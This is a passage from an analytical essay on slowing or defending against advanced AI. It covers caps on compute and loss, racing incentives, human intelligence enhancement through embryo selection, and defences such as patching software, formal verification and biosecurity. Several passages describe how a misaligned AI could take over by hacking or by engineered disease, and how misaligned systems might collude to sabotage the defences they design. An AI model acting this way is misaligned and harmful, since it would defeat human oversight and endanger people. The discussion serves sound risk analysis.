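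A limit on loss avoids the main weakness of a compute cap because it still works when algorithms improve. If a better algorithm reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the model is just as close to the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

Kaplan objects that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems using reinforcement learning, scores 142.5. If companies accept a limit on pretraining alone, Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. This matters for required optimization because reinforcement learning teaches a model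 to search for outputs that score well, while loss measures only how well it predicts. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable, and Kaplan thinks the measure would be easy to game.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses freely available reasoning models to estimate how much a cap would slow AI progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, is unsure it does, because companies under a cap would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

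Regulators could instead limit how much computing a company spends on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. This rule would be hard to evade but would leave no extra computing for safety research. They therefore try to exempt some safety work and outside use of the models, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

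All these schemes need someone other than the companies to check them. Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier in their essay, while Amodei and Kaplan suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The leading company has an interest in rules that freeze everyone's position, but it also gives up the most by slowing down alone, so its motives are hard to judge from its proposals.

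Governments have offered less detail. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures could help governments trust each other's reports, but a cap would still need a numerical limit, a way to measure compliance and a penalty for exceeding the limit.

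### Whether rivals could gain by waiting

Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may not be the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

Suppose a country values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at zero. Allowing for the risk of extinction, being first is worth 50, being second 16, and both waiting 63. Each country should then race if it expects its rival to race, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. Either outcome can last, so each side's beliefs about the other matter a great deal. Leaders who put the risk of extinction at only 5% would value being first at 95 and would race whatever they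 expected their rival to do. Evidence of the danger could therefore do more to bring about a halt than a better-designed treaty.

### Carlsmith's case for and against restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, supports serious efforts to restrain AI development. He argues that if people need more time to make AI safe and refuse to take it, their plan is to die. He also thinks people dismiss restraint too quickly because of today's politics. Governments may become more willing to act as AI changes people's lives, and the Second World War showed how much they can do when they feel threatened.

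Delay also prolongs other dangers that a safe superintelligence might greatly reduce. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He concludes that, to be worthwhile, another year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Waiting is clearly right if a year of research cuts the risk from 20% to 17%, but it does more harm than good once each further year cuts the risk by only 0.05 points, even if the remaining risk is still high.

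This reasoning favours a halt of several years, since the easiest safety research comes first, but it counts against the strictest conditions for ending a halt. A government that waits for near-certainty of safety could keep waiting long after research has stopped reducing the risk much. MIRI would probably answer that the risk starts so high, and alignment is so difficult, that a halt would remain useful for decades.

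Carlsmith's greatest worry is that a halt could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without building any AI itself. An international body would have staff from rival countries, so the United States would expect its secrets to reach China, and perhaps to pass from there to a hidden project. Countries could avoid this by sharing everything, merging their projects or approving nothing. But if they shared everything, the leader would lose its advantage, and a merged project would control an enormous amount of power. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian countries during a halt. Surveillance strict enough to find every secret project working on algorithms would be frightening in itself.

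Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the measures they propose, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is close and the halt is temporary, and it gets weaker the longer the inspectors keep their powers.

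### What the time is for

A halt only postpones the danger if alignment is no better understood when the halt ends. The rules of the halt therefore have to allow the work meant to make the next stage safe, and how long the halt must last depends on how long that work takes.

If people do the alignment research themselves, the halt needs nothing more from AI, but Carlsmith expects the research to take very long if the problem is hard, because there are so few researchers. He would rather use the time for automated alignment research, which needs capable models and enough computing to run them. MIRI's limits on computing might allow some of this. At the speed assumed above, 150 of the half-hour attempts in Anthropic's August trial would take about 10^20 operations, roughly a hundredth of the level at which developers would need approval. The research ban could be a bigger obstacle, because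 a better way to train a model to be honest may also work for training it to do other things.

Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on automated research, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares would first use the halt to make people smarter. Their plan would require less of AI than automated research does, but the halt would have to last until the smarter people existed and had done the research.

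## From 2023: Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky sums up his advice for using a halt as "back off and augment". Governments would stop the race to stronger AI, scientists would find ways to make people more intelligent, and the smarter people would then solve alignment. In a 2023 interview, he said that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he hoped human enhancement would work. The plan needs little or nothing from AI, because the enhanced people would do the hardest thinking.

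### Why more time might not be enough

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them, but that today's researchers' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. Alchemists, for example, believed they were learning to make gold. Scientists often hold on to a favourite theory until experiments force them to drop it. This usually does little harm because the world survives the mistake, but it might not survive a mistaken theory about superintelligence.

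More time would give today's researchers more convincing ideas to choose from, but unless their judgement also improved, no larger share of those ideas would be right. The same is true of an AI's proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, and would expect to succeed only when they actually would. Yudkowsky has not explained how such people would solve alignment. He has some guesses, but thinks anyone who still needs his hints isn't ready.

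*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 10^12 is that far above average, so producing one takes about 40 bits of optimization relative to an ordinary birth. Among the eight billion people alive today, there is probably nobody at that level. The essay argues that people alive now can't solve the necessary philosophical problems in the time available, which it puts at "some decades". This is a little weaker than the strong form of the pessimistic answer, because it leaves open whether they could solve them in several centuries.

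### Choosing among embryos

The simplest route already exists. A couple uses in vitro fertilization (IVF) to produce several embryos, and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, and the couple implants the embryo with the highest score. The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

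expected gain = *s* × *m*(*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* embryos is expected to be. The value of *m*(*n*) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the IQ gains from embryo selection in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They assumed that *s* is 7.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. With that value, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points, and choosing the best of 100 gains only about seven more.

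Current scores separate siblings less well than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. *s* is about 15*r*/√2, where *r* is the strength of a score within families and 1 would be perfect. The √2 is there because scores vary less between siblings than between strangers. The table compares Shulman and Bostrom's assumption with two actual predictors.

| Predictor | *r* | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
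| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 4.2 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| A commercial predictor from 2026 | 0.45 | 2.7 points | 7.3 points | 12.0 points |
| An earlier research score | 0.22 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |

The 2026 figure comes from a test on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). The figure is corrected for the errors of short intelligence tests. Without that correction, the best of ten embryos gains about 5.8 points, close to the six-point maximum that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, had calculated for any score of this type. The essay adds that a person's result typically changes by eight points when they retake a test a month later.

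Even 5.8 may be too high. The company has not published its full method, so outsiders can't check the predictor's accuracy. When the company compared siblings, it found that 88% of the score's effect remained. But *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, a study of other scores, found that about half their predictive power came from differences between families, which do not help in choosing between siblings.

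Ten healthy embryos is also optimistic. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern puts the median at about five, and some of those fail to implant. Selecting from five with the 2026 predictor would gain about 5.5 points before any losses. This is within the range of three to seven points that the company Heliospect offered its customers, according to *How to Make Superbabies*.

Choosing one embryo in ten is only 3.3 bits of optimization. Even the full gain of 11.5 IQ points would put the average child of average parents at the edge of the top 22%, far from one in 10^12. Widespread use would have a larger effect on the number of exceptional people. Raising the average IQ by 7.3 points would increase the number of children with IQs above 160 from about 32 to about 220 per million. But Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant, though probably not drastic, effects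 over 50 years, and each child needs at least two decades to become a researcher.

### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom thought that much larger gains would be possible if scientists could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm. *Iterated embryo selection* would then fit many generations into a few years:

1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and grow these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
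3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then implant the final embryos.

Seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points. At 11.5 points a round, ten rounds would be enough and would take about five years. Choosing the best of ten embryos each round would mean testing about 100 in total. In a single round, even the best of a trillion embryos from one couple would gain only about 53 points. As in the 20-step project, keeping the progress from each round makes an almost impossible search manageable without a strong AI.

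However, the check in each round is only a prediction, because nobody can measure an embryo's intelligence. Scientists derive the scores from people in the normal range, so a combination of variants that no one has had might be less useful than predicted, or harmful. Nobody would find out until the children grew up. The gains would also shrink as the useful variants became common in the remaining embryos.

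Gwern estimated, in about 2016 to 2020, that iterated selection was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. If the technique takes ten years to develop, the rounds of selection take five, and the children need 25 to grow up and train, the first researchers would start work in about 40 years.

Editing would change the variants directly, but a polygenic score mostly identifies variants that are correlated with higher intelligence, and these may only be near the ones that cause it. Each edit also adds very little and may damage the cell. If each edit added a fifth of a point and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious harm, a gain of 100 points would take 500 edits and seriously harm about 39% of the embryos. Jonathan Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos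 That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". He sees more promise in laboratory-grown eggs, which would give couples more embryos to choose from.

### Brain implants and emulation

Two other routes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A *brain–computer interface* reads signals from neurons, and some versions also send signals back. In January 2024 Neuralink implanted about 1,000 electrodes in its first patient, a paralysed man, who used them to move a cursor on a screen. A supporter of enhancement argues in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* that implants could in theory arrive much sooner than genetic methods.

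But restoring a lost ability is very different from making a gifted researcher better at philosophy. An implant might expand someone's working memory or connect several brains, but nobody knows how to do either well enough to produce a new Einstein. An implant might also connect the brain to a computer that does some of the thinking. If the computer supplies most of the extra intelligence, it is a powerful AI that someone has to align, and its owner could run it without the person.

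*Whole brain emulation* is another name for uploading, which MIRI once hoped an AI would make possible for fifty researchers. Scientists would have to record a brain's neurons and their connections, and work out how each part behaves. Carlsmith quotes a statement from early 2024 in which MIRI's leaders still gave uploading as their example of enhancement.

In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025, another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a millionth the volume of a human brain. A wiring diagram also doesn't show everything about how a brain works, such as how its connections change as it learns. Without much help from AI, emulating a person is probably decades away.

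Carlsmith lists ways that AI could help, including tracing connections, improving brain scanners, and assisting with neuroscience and animal experiments. A narrow system can trace a neuron through thousands of images, and people can check samples of its work. Turning the resulting map into a working mind is harder because it needs new theories about the brain. If only an AI with the scientific ability of the best human teams can find these theories in time, developers would again need MIRI's minimal AI, which was probably strong enough to be dangerous if misaligned.

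Emulation also brings back some of the dangers of AI. Whoever runs an emulated researcher could copy them thousands of times, speed them up or alter them. An emulation with subtle errors also might not share the original person's values. Children with edited genes, by contrast, would grow up at the usual speed, and nobody could copy them.

### How long the halt would have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement can't save anyone if AI development continues. They write that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even people well beyond Einstein probably couldn't align superintelligence under the pressure of a race. They expect a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades of work.

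This makes the plan depend on an exceptionally long halt. Even if algorithms improve at the slower rate of threefold a year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained without permission under MIRI's draft treaty after about eight and a half years. A 40-year halt would therefore have to stop most research on better algorithms, or keep lowering its limits until they covered ordinary computers.

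Supporters have two replies. One, in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that there is a substantial chance that AI will take long enough for genetic methods to arrive first, and that speeding up those methods is useful in any case. The claim about timing was easier to believe before the rapid progress of 2026. The other reply is that ordinary researchers could keep working on alignment during the halt, and if they solved it first, nobody would have to wait for the enhanced children to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement one of several options that don't rely on AI, and say that people who oppose it can still support a halt.

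### Unequal access and pressure on families

The benefits would not reach everyone equally. The 2026 predictor keeps only 66% of its effect in African Americans, so the best of ten embryos would gain about 4.8 points instead of 7.3. Gwern thinks that if only today's IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. Regulation is also weak. There are no agreed standards for how accurate a score must be before parents use it to choose an embryo, according to Live Science (2026), and companies are under little pressure to reveal the science behind their services.

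A small government programme could reach the target without changing the whole population, but coercion would be a more serious problem. The children would be born because the state wanted them to do a particular job. A government that thought human survival depended on them might pressure parents to take part and the children to become alignment researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have to weigh such problems against extinction, and that modest enhancement would be good for the world anyway. The first point is strong if there is no better plan. They don't explain in either point how to protect the children's freedom to refuse.

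### What smarter people would do

Some of the enhanced people might build dangerous AI themselves. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) concludes that enhancement would still reduce the risk on balance, though a sequel collects reasons why it might not. During a halt, fewer enhanced people would go into AI research, because it would no longer be an attractive career. But small groups could undermine a halt by discovering algorithms that need few chips, and exceptionally clever people are the most likely to discover them.

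Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so their motives would be much easier to understand than an AI's. The enhanced people would also only need to be clever enough to solve alignment, not vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the danger of a power grab, but think it is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only gradually, and work in a well-designed institution.

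This is an advantage over automated alignment research, since people have thousands of years of experience judging each other's characters. But someone would still have to check the enhanced researchers' solution, and if nobody else could follow it, people would have to trust both the researchers' motives and their judgement.

People's judgement might not improve as much as their intelligence. Isaac Newton, one of the greatest scientists in history, spent years on alchemy, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example of self-deception. They could answer that Newton was below the level they have in mind, but nobody has evidence about people above it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls for wisdom, taste and judgement as well as cleverness, but the main test behind the 2026 predictor has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Selecting very hard for that score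 could produce people who are brilliant at puzzles but as overconfident as anyone else.

If overconfidence is the main problem, a research institute might be able to reduce it in less than 20 years by recording its staff's predictions, promoting those whose confidence matches their results, and paying outsiders to find errors. But these methods would work best on questions with known answers, and a good record on those might not carry over to predictions about superintelligence, which nobody has built.

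## From 2023: Defensive tools

Enhancing researchers would take decades, and AI development would have to stop for about as long. Defensive tools could be ready much sooner, and people can build them while development continues. If computers were very hard to break into and new diseases couldn't spread far, a misaligned AI would have fewer ways to disempower humanity, and people who misuse AI would do less harm. Good defences therefore raise the danger threshold, and many of them need little or no AI.

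### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this plan in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin argued that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and calls for unusual care. He wanted to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and called this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc.

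Buterin at first preferred building defensive tools to slowing AI down, according to Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. In January 2025 he added a fallback in case making companies liable for harm wasn't enough. Governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people more time to get ready. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him on how he thought an AI could take over, which was by hacking people's computers, creating a "super-plague", or convincing people to distrust each other. Cyber defence addresses the hacking, biological defence addresses the plague, and he hoped tools such as prediction markets would help against distrust.

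Later proposals applied the idea to society as a whole. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, assumes that dangerous abilities will eventually spread because the cost of building a given AI keeps falling. It looks for ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads widely, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

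### The search for software flaws

AI is well suited to finding known types of software flaw because someone can test a predicted failure by running the program. If one place in a million in a large program has such a flaw, finding it takes about 20 bits of optimization. But a machine can easily make and check many attempts, so no single attempt has to be very clever.

The number of newly recorded software flaws rose sharply in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker had a slightly lower count, and put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in September (The Stack, 2026). In October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft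 Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. VulnCheck (2026) also counted about 200 flaws that attackers used within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

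Google's researchers, who count differently, found more growth, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They think the main cause is that attackers now turn high-risk flaws into working attacks faster, often after a fix is already public. If so, once a fix is released, defenders have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. The low share also reflects the attackers of 2026, who were mostly people and needed only a few working attacks. A misaligned AI might use flaws that criminals ignore.

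### Repair falls behind

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws and reported what it found to the *maintainers*, the people who look after each program and are often volunteers. The table shows how far work on the flaws had progressed by 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

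| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's separate public ledger showed a lower fix rate, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 reported but not fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger probably misses many repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 officially recorded flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

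VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. The dashboard shows a larger increase. It listed 421 fixes in early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers made about 208 more in roughly two months. Even by that count, the models found more than 50 possible flaws for each one fixed. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need between three and four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. However, many of these reports were recent, and maintainers always need time to make repairs.

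Checking the reports takes a lot of human work. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them and offered a scanner they could run themselves, which moved much of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones.

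The clear test therefore covers less than it seems to, because a program can show that a fault exists, but someone has to decide whether it matters. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. When an AI rates nearly every flaw as urgent, its ratings don't help a volunteer decide what to repair first.

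Companies that own their code and employ people to repair it have a better record of fixing flaws. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the company's usual number of fixes, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies had access to the same AI as the open-source projects, so the difference probably came from having staff to check the findings, write repairs and test that nothing else broke.

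### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two serious flaws that were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could turn them into an attack at the time. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, showed that an attack was possible.

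Calif told the PHP Foundation privately, and the largest web hosts received the repairs before the public release on 21 October. This mostly worked, and the wave of successful break-ins that Whittaker had feared did not follow. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October and that attempts became widespread soon after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and Whittaker expected repairs to continue for some time because so many separate organisations run the software.

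More optimization would not have helped much with the slowest parts of this work. The maintainers could have fixed the bugs in 2024 without AI if they had had the time and a reason to hurry. Once the fix existed, someone still had to install it on millions of servers, some of whose owners may not know they use PHP. Whittaker adds that bug reports to the foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

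Funding doesn't automatically go where it is most needed. 80,000 Hours advertised a programme for defensive start-ups that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. An investor can profit from a new security product, but nobody earns a return from maintaining PHP, which most of the web depends on.

### Software with a proof

*Formal verification* tries to show that a program has no flaws left by proving mathematically that it always behaves as its specification requires. Repairing flaws one by one can't show this. Buterin considers formal verification one of the foundations of cyber defence, together with secure hardware and *sandboxing*, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer.

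The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part that controls what every other program may do). Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools. At the same rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has around 40 million lines, would take about 92,000 person-years, and probably more because Linux wasn't designed to make proofs easy.

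Strong AI could do most of this work, and nobody would have to trust it, as with Arbital's theorem-proving oracle. For a large system, the hardest step may be the specification, because people would have to write down everything important that an email program or a hospital network must never do.

Engineers can avoid part of that problem by verifying a small core and using it to keep the other components separate from one another. A US military research programme tried this on an unmanned helicopter, with seL4 as the core. The programme gave professional hackers control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer system, but they could not reach the flight controls from there. This approach also protects old software, since a flaw in one compartment does less damage.

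The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor behaved as its makers described. In 2018, researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak private data between programs even when the software had no errors. Verification can eliminate whole categories of software flaws, but a very capable attacker would target whatever the proof left out, including the people who run the system.

### Defence against disease

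Biological defence depends less on AI. One part is surveillance, in which laboratories read the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers. They can look for known viruses, or for any unfamiliar sequence that is quickly becoming more common. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 100,000 has the disease, instead of one in 1,000, gives about 20 days' extra warning. AI can help sort the sequences, but someone has to collect the samples and officials have to act on the warning.

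Protective equipment needs hardly any new science. A good respirator filters out at least 95% of small particles, and reusable ones can last for months. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt argued for having enough respirators to keep essential workers safe in a severe pandemic, so that supplies of food, water and electricity continue. Governments could buy them now. The difficult part is storing enough, making sure they fit and getting them to people in time.

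*Far-UVC* is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria in the air but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC lamps, running within an exposure limit for skin, reduced the number of live bacteria by about 98%. The lamps also produce some ozone, and researchers have less evidence about the effects of many years of exposure. Addressing these problems requires long safety studies and good ventilation more than a clever new design.

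Vaccines show most clearly how little of a tool's development time can go to design. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome, and regulators authorised it 11 months later. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. The rest of the time went mostly on trials and expanding production. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days by preparing designs, trial sites and factories in advance. AI could help more with a virus for which nobody knows what a vaccine should target.

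These measures don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If respirators prevent 50% of infections, cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, and early isolation prevents 30% of what remains, each person infects 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 others, and the outbreak shrinks. The measures also work the same way whether a virus came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack, so governments have ordinary public-health reasons to pay for them.

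| Defence | What AI could add | What the defence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Finding flaws and drafting repairs | Owners install repairs before attackers act |
| Formal verification | Writing most of the proofs | The specification is complete and the hardware behaves as described |
| Disease surveillance | Picking out suspicious sequences | Samples include infected people, and officials respond |
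| Respirators | Very little | People have them, and wear them properly |
| Far-UVC | Very little | The disease spreads through indoor air, and long exposure is safe |
| Faster vaccines | Designing candidates for unfamiliar viruses | Trials and factories are ready |

### Whether equal tools are enough

The optimistic view is that defenders will win if they get the same AI as attackers, but sooner. Defenders can see private code, search it before release and send one repair to every user. Shared blind spots make a second reviewer of alignment research much less useful, but they do little harm here because attackers can't use a flaw that their own AI also misses.

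Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and today's best AI can find 900. After defenders repair those, attackers with the same AI find nothing. If the next model can find another 50, defenders again need access before attackers do, with enough time to repair those flaws and get the repairs installed. Defenders need this adaptation buffer for each new model. The leading companies are only months apart, so the buffer may be too short for open-source maintainers, who would need years to repair the flaws already reported to them. Faster repair would therefore help defenders more than better search.

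Layers of protection weaken the common reply that defenders must close every gap while an attacker needs only one. If an attacker has to pass four independent barriers and gets through each one time in ten, an attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. Succeeding takes about 13 bits of optimization, and each failed attempt may alert the defenders. But an attacker who passes each barrier nine times in ten will pass all four about two-thirds of the time.

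The barriers may not be independent either, since a dishonest administrator might be able to open all of them. Protection against the strongest attacker has to cover staff, buildings, chips and suppliers as well as code, and AI can't search these other areas as quickly or test them as clearly as it can code. The best models can already break into hardened company networks in simulations, so this kind of attacker is no longer entirely hypothetical.

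### Human misuse and misaligned AI

Defence is most promising against people who misuse AI. Most of them have limited skill and money, and many will give up or choose an easier target. A misaligned AI could be more capable than anything the defenders have, and it might keep trying for as long as it can run.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, thinks people underestimate defence even in a scenario where a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin objects that a world with such advanced medicine would also have much better defences against disease, and asks what happens if both sides gain great powers from AI. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but the scenario is set in a world with vastly more advanced technology.

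His argument requires defenders to have powerful AI that is really on their side. If the most capable systems are all misaligned and cooperate with each other, those same systems will design the defences and could leave weaknesses in them or simply do poor work. Having more AI companies wouldn't necessarily solve this, because models that learn from similar data by similar methods may have similar faults.

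This is a smaller problem for defences that people can test. A laboratory can measure how many particles a respirator stops, whoever designed it. People can also install these defences before a dangerous AI exists. The problem is much greater for a defence that must constantly make new judgements, such as an AI that monitors a network for intruders. Such a defence may have to be as smart as the system it guards against, as Bengio said of guardrails.

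Companies already let AI agents write their code and operate their computers, so a misaligned AI could start with access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. Sandboxing can limit what such an agent reaches, but each restriction also makes the agent less useful to the company.

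## From 2025: AI help with judgement, negotiation and verification

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a Forethought paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for AI tools that would help people decide how fast to develop AI and agree on limits. Defensive tools make attacks harder but don't help with either. The proposed tools would help people anticipate developments, find terms that rivals can accept and check that everyone keeps to them. People would still make the decisions and enforce the agreements.

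### Bringing useful tools forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising applications into three clusters:

- *Epistemic* tools help people understand their situation. Examples are forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI help with philosophy.
- *Coordination* tools help groups with different interests work together, for example by negotiating or by verifying a treaty.
- *Risk-targeted* tools deal with a particular danger. Automated alignment research, computer security and disease surveillance belong here.

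Companies will eventually build many of these tools anyway, but AI is improving so fast that getting them a few months earlier could matter, especially if a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. To speed this up, Forethought suggests that researchers collect examples of good work for AI to learn from and build tests that measure progress. It also suggests that designers make interfaces officials will actually use, and that companies or governments reserve computing power for the most important tools. Most of this can be done without anyone's permission, unlike slowing down a dangerous technology, which usually requires wide agreement.

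Forecasting gives an idea of how much time such efforts can gain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized forecasters, which are usually the same models with extra software to guide their research. Start-ups built that software because accurate forecasts are valuable. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Checking treaties offers no comparable profit, so a donor would probably gain more time by paying for verification tools than for forecasting tools.

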